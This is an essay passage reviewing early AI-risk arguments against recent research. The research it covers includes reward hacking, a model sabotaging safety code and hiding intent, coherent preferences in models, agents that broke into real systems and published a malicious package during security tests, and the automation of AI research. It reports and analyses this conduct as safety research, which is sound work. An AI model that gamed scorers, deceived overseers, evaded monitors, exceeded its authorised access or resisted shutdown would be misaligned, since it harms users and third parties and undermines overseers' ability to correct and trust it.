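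One defender of MIRI compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a random number and asking whoever answers. Both instructions are short, but nobody thinks that being able to phone a stranger has made AI much safer. A critic replied that the stranger would be too slow and know too little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that decides, with access to the same information, and can answer as many questions as necessary.

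MIRI's defenders then asked for a concrete plan that used good language models to make a superintelligence safe. Somebody suggested making AI systems think aloud in text that people could check. The defenders thought this might help a little, but didn't think it solved a major part of the problem. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues acknowledged that neither of them had expected AI to use language so well before it could match people at science.

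Another reader noticed that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of his supporters meant the judgements people give when asked. MIRI often meant what people would conclude if they knew much more and thought much longer, as in coherent extrapolated volition. Any thoughtful adult can provide the ordinary judgements, but working out the improved ones might take new moral ideas, and the reader thought this was far beyond GPT-4.

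Barnett agreed that GPT-4 hadn't done that, but didn't think it needed to. Yudkowsky had advised people to start with AI that performs limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. He had thought that even for these tasks it would be hard to tell the machine which side effects to avoid, and GPT-4 was progress on that problem. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* supports this lower standard. It argues that developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, because such an AI leaves much more room for error than one that pursues its own picture of the best future as hard as it can.

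Barnett seems right that the early writers expected this part of the problem to be harder than it turned out to be, at least for everyday judgements and limited tasks. This weakens any argument that AI will kill people because nobody can tell it what to avoid. But Yudkowsky and Bensinger had given another reason for concern well before language models existed: even a developer who can consult a good specification of values still has to train a machine to follow it.

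### Hibbard's proposal in practice

The usual way of training language models with human feedback is close to what Hibbard proposed in 2001, because it scores the model's answers with a network that predicts people's approval. Developers commonly start this network from a pretrained language model, so it can already interpret much of what people mean. In this way, understanding helps with the problem of making a machine care about what we mean, because it improves the signal that shapes the machine's behaviour.

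Two large differences from Hibbard's plan are that developers can replace the judging network when they find a fault in it, and that the finished model doesn't use it when acting. A fault in the judging network can still affect what the model learns, as three OpenAI researchers showed in 2022. They used a large network in place of human raters so that they could get its ratings as often as they liked. They trained smaller networks to imitate those ratings, then optimised a language model's answers for the highest rating from one of the smaller networks.

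At first the answers improved by both standards. As the optimisation continued, the imitator's ratings kept rising while the original judge's levelled off and then fell, because the model had found answers that the imitator overrated. Imitators that were larger or trained on more ratings did better, so Hibbard was partly right that a more capable recogniser is harder to exploit. But Yudkowsky was right that a recogniser can work well on ordinary cases and fail once another system searches hard for whatever the recogniser rates highest.

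### Understanding the task and cheating anyway

To say that an AI "understands what we mean" can be to make any of three claims:

- It can state what people want.
- Training can make it act on what people want.
- It will continue to do so when it could get a better score by doing something else.

Much evidence now supports the claim that AI can state what people want, at least in familiar cases, because anyone can ask a language model and judge the answer. Even systems that behave badly can often state what people want. The clearest examples come from reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

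METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported several cases in June 2025. In one, METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a faster version of a program. The model's code searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out, and returned it. The code also interfered with the timing so that the program looked very fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had intended, and o3 answered no every time.

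o3 understood the request but did something else, which is almost exactly the combination that Hibbard and Loosemore found incoherent. This doesn't show that o3 had a stable goal of getting high scores. It may only have learned habits in training that a certain kind of task triggers, and it might have condemned the cheating when asked without considering the question while it worked.

The same tests also contain evidence that training can make a model act on what people want. METR found cheating in about 30% of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks. One likely reason is that the model could often see the scoring program in the research tasks. So training had produced a system that usually did the work, but cheated much more often when it could clearly see how. Everyday use supports the same conclusion, since people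 wouldn't pay for assistants that regularly ignored their requests.

The claim that AI will keep acting on people's wishes when another course scores better has the weakest support. In October 2025, three researchers tested it with programming tasks whose automatic tests they had changed to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. On one version of the tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. The tasks were deliberately extreme, and a programmer might sometimes have good reason to trust the tests over the instructions. But a model that acted only on the user's wishes would have pointed out the contradiction much more often.

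### What learning to cheat does to a model

Cheating at programming tasks is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an experiment on whether it leads to anything worse. The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers took a pretrained language model and trained it further on documents that described ways to cheat at programming tasks. One way is to make the program stop early with the code that signals success, so that all the tests appear to have passed.
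2. They trained the model by reinforcement on real programming tasks from Claude's own training, choosing tasks that they knew were open to such tricks.
3. They tested it for other kinds of bad behaviour that they had never trained it to show, such as deception, sabotage and helping people with malicious plans.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected, and at that point in training its scores on all the tests for other bad behaviour rose sharply. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project's code 12% of the time, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. In about half of its responses to simple questions, such as ones about its goals, its private reasoning showed an intention to appear better behaved than it was.

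The researchers then tried to repair the model with ordinary human-feedback training, using prompts that resembled chat conversations. The model became well behaved in conversations like these but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. This is a real example of the problem the tank story was supposed to illustrate, in which behaviour learned in one kind of situation doesn't carry over to another. Training on a wider variety of situations worked better.

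In a more surprising remedy, the researchers changed one line of the model's training instructions so that cheating counted as acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The tricks and rewards were the same, so the difference must have come from what the tricks meant in that context. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat against instructions also tend to lie and do harm, while people who cheat with permission do not. Training it to cheat against instructions would then have made it more like the first group in general.

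If so, both sides of the old dispute missed something. Hibbard expected a machine's understanding of people to keep it safe, and Yudkowsky thought this understanding need not affect the machine's goals. In this experiment, the model's understanding of human behaviour seems to have made its own behaviour change for the worse when it cheated against its instructions, and for the better when it had permission.

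The experiment doesn't show that models in normal use behave this way, because the researchers described the tricks to the model and selected tasks where the tricks would work. But the tasks came from real training, and nobody rewarded the sabotage or the deception. A developer who missed a flaw in the scoring could produce the same conditions. Giving the model permission to cheat would then limit the wider damage, but it wouldn't make the model do the task, and users would still receive programs that only appeared to work.

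## Do trained systems have stable goals?

The model that behaved well in chat and badly as an agent had the same weights in both settings. A network has no list of goals to read, so Anthropic's researchers couldn't look up which behaviour was closer to the model's real aim. They could only infer an aim, mostly from what the model did.

Yudkowsky's adding machine of 2001 suggests that a system's goal can be identified from its behaviour, because an observer could guess the machine's goal without finding the number 67 stored anywhere inside it. A network can count as having a goal if it finds another route to some result when the first one fails, and if it changes what it does once it believes that something else would work better. Its choices should also be consistent with each other, and its mistakes should tend in one direction rather than vary at random.

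A goal can pass all these tests and still be short-lived. Someone running for a train, for example, has that goal only until the doors close. The early writers worried about goals that would stay the same in every situation and that a machine would defend against its makers.

The three views of the early case suggest different answers about whether trained systems have stable goals. If Omohundro was right, a system's aims should become more consistent as it becomes more capable, until it pursues a single aim in every situation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something broadly similar, though they think training will first produce a tangle of drives. Goldstein and Salib's picture of roughly human systems fits better with a bundle of habits, each tied to certain situations. Hubinger and colleagues thought aims would form in some kinds of training and not in others, so two equally capable systems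 could differ greatly.

### Do a model's choices fit together?

If coherence arguments are right, capable agents will avoid circular preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this in language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Models don't always answer the same way twice, so the researchers repeated the questions and presented each pair in both orders.

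They then looked for utilities that would predict the answers. They gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, to allow for inconsistent answers. If the parrot has an average of 1, a goldfish has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The better these utilities predict the answers, the more the model resembles an agent with a utility function.

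The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a loop like the Memphis traveller's. Choosing by coin flip would produce loops in 25% of triples, because three comparisons can come out in eight ways and two of those are loops. The larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results. In small two-stage scenarios, they tended to value the first stage according to how likely it was to lead to a good ending, much as a subgoal gets its desirability from its supergoal.

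Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict the utilities from a model's internal activity while it read about an outcome. In larger models, these predictions were nearly as good as the utilities fitted to the model's answers. This is the closest anyone has come to finding the parcel robot's table inside a language model, but it doesn't show that the model uses anything like a table when it acts. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time.

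The numbers also depend on the wording. GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. A reader reran part of the experiment with the original question, in which the model chose between two groups of people being saved, and got a ratio of about 6 to 1. When the reader added that the people in the other group would die, the ratio fell to 1.7 to 1. The model may have taken the original question to be about which news it would rather hear. One of the researchers replied that they had meant to ask roughly that. The researcher agreed that the models had no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering also brought the ratios much closer to one.

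The order of the options also affects models' answers. A model that always picks the first option, whatever it is, counts as exactly indifferent once the researchers average over both orders. The researchers defended this because people who don't care may also just say "A". But averaging can make a model's answers look more consistent than they would in any single conversation. *Style over Story* (2025) cites several studies in which small changes in phrasing or order shifted models' answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that how closely a model's stated values match its choices in concrete dilemmas depends on whether it may answer "equal preference" or "depends". Economists who had models divide money in simple games found that most models preferred equal shares, but hiding the social context moved their choices towards the larger payoff.

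The reader's rerun ranked the countries in the same order both times, so the wording alone didn't create the preferences. Large models therefore have fairly consistent leanings, which become more orderly with size, as Omohundro would have expected. But a maximizer trades one thing against another at definite rates, and adding a clause to the question changed the models' rates by a factor of three or four.

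The larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues point out that disliking such a future is different from resisting it. In fictional test scenarios, some models have acted to avoid a shutdown (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026), and some have acted to keep developers from changing their aims.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

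A system's failures are another source of evidence. Suppose three robots are each meant to stop on a painted line, and somebody measures how many centimetres past the line each one stops in four attempts. The total error is the average squared distance from the line.

| Robot | Stops at | Consistent part (bias²) | Random part (variance) | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
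| B | −3, 3, −3, 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 1, 5, 1, 5 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The consistent part is the square of the robot's average miss, and the random part measures how far its stops scatter around their average. Robot A behaves as if aiming at a spot 3 cm past the line. Robot B misses by just as much, but its stops are too scattered to be explained by aiming at any one spot.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used the same split to ask whether a capable AI's failure will look more like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like an industrial accident. They gave models multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, bugs to fix in real software, and questions about matters such as being disconnected. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, and each usually answered every question at least 30 times.

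The random share of the error rose with the length of the work in every setting the researchers tried. It was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer and in programming tasks that took more actions. It was also higher in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones, although the longer attempts were about as accurate. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every sample.

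On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the random share of their errors stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks were better both at heading for the right point and at taking a long series of steps without wandering, but the first ability improved faster with size.

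Averaging several attempts reduces the random part. If a model answers a question 32 times, the variance of the average is about 1/32 that of a single answer. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

The paper provoked several objections. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that consistency stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments, and that the random share is a poor guide to danger anyway. For example, a robot that stops a tenth of a millimetre to either side of the line is very accurate, even though its random share is 100%. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that the effect of length may come from the questions, because a long chain of plausible reasoning can lead to any of the possible answers, while a short one may lead to only one or two.

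Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, answered that two of the three main comparisons of size or intelligence did show more scatter in the more intelligent systems. But those two were the bowl experiment and a survey in which people ranked animals, celebrities, companies and AI models, and neither reveals much about what language models aim at. His defense of the effect of task length, which he called "extremely robust", was stronger. He also argued that a scheming AI would show up in the measurements, because it would reach the same unwanted result every time. That is true of an AI that acts on its plan, but one that behaved well during tests, like the cleaning robot that leaves the plants alone while people are watching, would make no error to measure.

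Another of the researchers conceded that they had measured only whether errors agree across separate attempts, not whether errors within one attempt agree. This is a serious gap, because an agent could choose a different bad plan in each of ten runs and pursue each plan for hours. Its errors would vary across the runs, so it would look like a hot mess, but the people affected by any one run would face a machine that consistently pursued a single bad plan.

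### Four break-ins

Something like this happened in 2026, when Claude models broke into real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September. Each model had to retrieve secret information, the "flag", from a target computer. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. They said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In each run, one copy of a model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

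In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, which included publishing a malicious software package that it expected its target to install. Publishing the package required an account with PyPI, the main public store of Python software, and the account required an email address. The model tried to get a phone number so it could register the address, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found another email provider. Fifteen outside systems, apparently all security scanners, installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

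This behaviour easily passes the adding-machine test, since the model kept finding new routes to the same result. It is also a small example of instrumental convergence, because the model looked for money, though only to solve the exercise. In all four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other copies and no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. It attributed the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning.

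The researchers also replayed parts of three of the runs with small changes, to see what would make the models stop.

| Model | Change to the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, just before its next action | It stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating flatly that it had reached the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
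| An internal research model | Permission to give up, without penalty, if the test environment had failed | It gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | It left the real company's system alone in every replay, compared with about 31% without the note |

A machine with a fixed final goal wouldn't react in these ways. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer would resist any attempt to stop it and would have no use for permission to give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, accidentally made its own target unreachable and then tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of another error in the set-up. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into somebody else's machine.

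The goal in these cases came from the instructions, and another instruction could often cancel it. But the goal seems to have become harder to cancel as the model kept working. On Mythos 5, the reminder lost more than half its effect after three turns of the model's own activity. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect".

The task also seems to have influenced what Mythos 5 believed. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the run on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real system in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints made it acknowledge more often that a target might be real. At one point it did so in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before.

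A goal that influences a system's beliefs fits what Carlsmith called messy goal-directedness. Such a goal may also be harder to supervise. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did because it relied on the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the program flagged about half.

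The finding that the models had no further goals deserves some caution. It comes from the company that made them, though METR has signed an agreement to investigate independently. It also relies partly on the models' own explanations, and Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers told it that nobody operating the test would read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Still, the researchers had the full record of the models' thousands of actions, and a hidden long-term plan would probably have left some trace there.

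### What training rewards

Mythos 5 was unusual even among Anthropic's models. In a simulated version of its test, it took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The models that did harm usually wrote, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to the real world. But Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of the three, so recklessness evidently doesn't simply increase with capability.

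Anthropic couldn't find a single cause, but one likely contributor was its decision to leave out some deliberately impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because its employees found it more useful. The company now considers this a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1, while a version later trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8.

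Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, have tried to measure directly what training makes a model aim at. In one example, a copy of the model saved late in training received a request for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray note indicating that the grader, the program that scores answers, rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

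A single example like this can have several explanations. The model may have thought that the user wanted an even number after all. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore set two authorities against each other:

1. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in computer programs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the longer way. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences.
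2. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, with no mention of graders.
3. They subtracted the second copy's rate of compact loops from the first copy's. If the first copy uses them in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the "grader gap" is 50 points.

A model that aims to please neither authority would have a gap of zero, and one that favours the leadership would have a negative gap. The test relies on Yudkowsky's point, from his wet-sponge example, that actions depend on beliefs as well as goals. If changing a model's belief about graders changes its behaviour, then pleasing the grader is at least part of its goal.

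The researchers tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the leadership, stayed small. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish the task without it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

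The method also gave sensible results on models whose leanings the researchers already knew. Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained an open model to cheat. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had picked up a weaker habit of cheating.

This is probably the best evidence so far that, as Hubinger and colleagues predicted, training can produce a goal without anyone writing it down. But most of the measurements concern programming style, and the checkpoints were not finished products. Højmark and colleagues also can't say whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. The difference matters because only the second kind of model would have a lasting aim to protect.

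In August 2026, Anthropic looked for longer-term aims in a large model it had trained on 80 tasks from its normal training that the company knew were open to reward hacking. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulated tests, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the current episode (a single attempt at a task). The model therefore seems to have lacked the longer-term concern that Hubinger and colleagues considered necessary for deception.

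Such a model can still be dangerous. Anthropic ran a simplified simulation of a real attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Eight of its production models never carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had learned to cheat in training did so in 38% of runs.

### How long an aim can last

These results fit the third view best. The consistent aims researchers have found so far concern the task at hand or the reward for it, and they are stronger after some kinds of training than after others. A bundle of habits explains much of the other behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes recent models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data or coached whistleblowers while working as agents. It is hard to think of one goal that would explain both helping with fraud and helping to expose wrongdoing,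 although different models could have different aims.

Nobody has shown that a language model has a single final goal that it pursues in every situation. The models in these experiments also had little reason to acquire one, since they were trained on separate tasks that ended. Developers now want agents that can work for days or weeks. Agents still often fail at long tasks, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, attributes this partly to errors that accumulate. Training that removes those errors will have to reward a system for returning to its purpose after distractions and setbacks. An agent with a month-long assignment would then have some reason to avoid being switched off during that month, even if its aim ended with the job.

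## Has self-improvement come, and does it produce one winner?

The seed AI imagined in 2001 was a single program that edited its own code and soon needed no help from people. The leading AI companies now have something more like a partly automated research department. AI agents write most of the code and run many of the experiments, while people decide what to work on. The result is a new network, trained on a large cluster of chips, that replaces the old one. No known system improves itself by reading its own weights and editing them like source code. Even when a model writes training examples for its successor, gradient descent adjusts the weights.

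Such a department could still produce Good's intelligence explosion. But the department needs chips, electricity and staff, which affect both how fast it can go and how far one company can get ahead.

### Drexler's automated research

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described this kind of improvement before language models could write much useful software. K. Eric Drexler, who had made molecular nanotechnology famous in the 1980s, published the report at Bostrom's institute. He started from the fact that AI research and development consists of tasks. As AI systems learn to do more tasks, they will also take over some of these, and the better AI that results can take over more.

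In Drexler's account, no system has to rewrite itself. Improvement happens across many systems, most of them specialised, and people can choose what each one is for. Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that can perform practically any task on request, including developing new services. He thought this was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion and that self-transforming agents had "no natural role" in it. Any technique that let an agent improve itself would first help developers speed up their ordinary research. So by the time somebody could easily build a self-modifying agent, the world would already have superintelligent tools, and the agent would add little.

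Drexler also argued that human oversight need not slow the research, because people could guide and monitor it from outside the main loop. But he didn't think the arrangement was safe, because AI services could help malicious people or help somebody build the kind of dangerous agent he considered unnecessary.

His account of where improvement would come from was closer to the truth than the seed AI story, but he was less right about the tools. Developers found general agents useful for research, and they now sell and use agents that work alone for hours. These agents have the recklessness that Mythos 5 showed in its security test. A company that builds them to speed up its own research ends up with general agents as well as the research.

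### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In March, the median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

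One of the company's regular tests resembles the old picture of a machine that speeds up its own thinking. The company asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI, without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But the program had a lot of room for improvement, so these results are not a reason to expect a similar gain in training a large model.

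Anthropic also gave a team of agents an open question from safety research, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor and 100% if it did as well as it would with correct answers to learn from. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the question and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

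Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments at which a colleague had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. In a comparison set of 127 moments at which the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview can often improve on a mistake, which is useful, but it isn't yet a better judge of research than the people it works with.

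OpenAI gives a similar account. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

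People can also still stop the process, though Yudkowsky had told designers not to count on this. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which its models trained and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted experiments with Astra, its most capable model. The chips assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. So OpenAI could stop a particular model easily enough, but it hardly reduced total experimentation.

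### Is AI progress getting faster?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating whether self-improvement had begun. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did in the year and a half before. METR mainly measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

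Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It also covers mostly tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

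If AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The steps are easier to follow with some invented numbers:

1. Suppose that better methods and larger training runs used to contribute 10 points of progress a year each. If training runs keep growing as before and total progress doubles from 20 points to 40, better methods must now contribute 30 points, three times as many.
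2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output goes up with the square root of each. To triple output with the same computing power, a company needs nine times the labour.
3. The easiest ideas go first, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month.

Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra estimates that labour was multiplied by four to nine at the start of the acceleration and by perhaps ten now, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in one. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. The two figures are surprisingly close, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The calculation also starts from METR's doubling, so it isn't separate evidence that the doubling happened or that AI caused it.

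A rival explanation is that Anthropic's models began improving faster because of a new kind of training, not automated research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, later argued that OpenAI's models had sped up in a very similar way in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement to think at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistance then, because the agents weren't good enough. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

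This is a serious objection to the public part of METR's case. METR thought other factors had probably contributed a good deal in late 2025, and its belief that AI is the main cause now rests on evidence it couldn't publish.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, provides a different kind of measurement, the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. The loss, which he gives as "log-perplexity", measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case OpenAI code that the models had not trained on. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). With the usual natural logarithms, a model with a loss of 0.99 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability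 of about 37%, and a model with a loss of 0.76 gave it about 47%. Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

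The ratio is so large partly because the earlier line is so flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI was making most of its progress in the later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that the company had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used chips it already had. If the 0.76 model dates from the middle of 2026, the average fall since GPT-4 is about 0.046 a year, only around twice the early rate. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

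Broader measures of ability don't show the break seen in the loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Loss doesn't measure that. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that loss also leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response to Pachocki.

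Progress has probably sped up at both companies, but it is much less clear how much of this is due to AI doing the research. That is what matters for a takeoff, because automated research could make each gain help produce the next, whereas a better training method gives a company one large gain.

### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

In 2025, Tom Davidson and a colleague at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tried to forecast what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. They thought there was about a 60% chance that better software alone would then produce more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years' worth in that time.

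*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour. More labour adds to the total research effort, though less than one might hope, because experiments also need computing power. More effort produces better AI. With a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates by itself only if the whole loop is strong enough.

To see what "strong enough" means, suppose a company gains 10 points on the index in a year, and the next 10 points take twice as much effort. Suppose also that the company gets no more chips, so total effort grows only with the square root of labour.

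| Effect of each 10-point gain on research labour | Effect on total effort | Second gain takes | Third gain takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 1.4 times | 17 months | 24 months |
| Multiplies it by 4 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months |
| Multiplies it by 8 | 2.8 times | 8.5 months | 6 months |

In the top row, AI does a lot of research, but progress still slows. So if AI doubles a company's research labour, that doesn't prove an intelligence explosion has begun.

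Davidson concluded that AI was adding much more labour than he had expected, which strengthens the first stage. He changed his mind less about the second stage. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled although its training compute didn't grow any faster, so extra labour evidently helps even without extra chips. But a shortage of chips could still stop the acceleration at, say, five times the present pace. Some methods may also show their value only in very large training runs, and even excellent researchers couldn't find those methods with the chips they have. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is still "far from inevitable".

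People can be a bottleneck too. If programming is half of a project and becomes ten times as fast, the project becomes only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Anthropic has found that its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, which counts against Drexler's hope that oversight need not slow research down. Companies can also give the review to AI, as Anthropic has begun to do, but then people oversee less of the work.

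In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that automating AI research would transform the wider world as quickly as it transformed the research itself. They take such automation seriously and expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they don't assume that automation ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change.

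Much of AI research is on the favourable side of that chasm, because researchers can measure whether a program runs faster or a loss falls. Their argument therefore gives less reason to expect slow progress inside an AI company than slow change outside it. It does count against a sudden takeover, because a company whose software suddenly improved would still need factories, customers and permits, and those would come no faster than before. The argument is less reassuring if an AI can get what it needs by breaking into computers, where it already works fast.

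### Would an AI build its own replacement?

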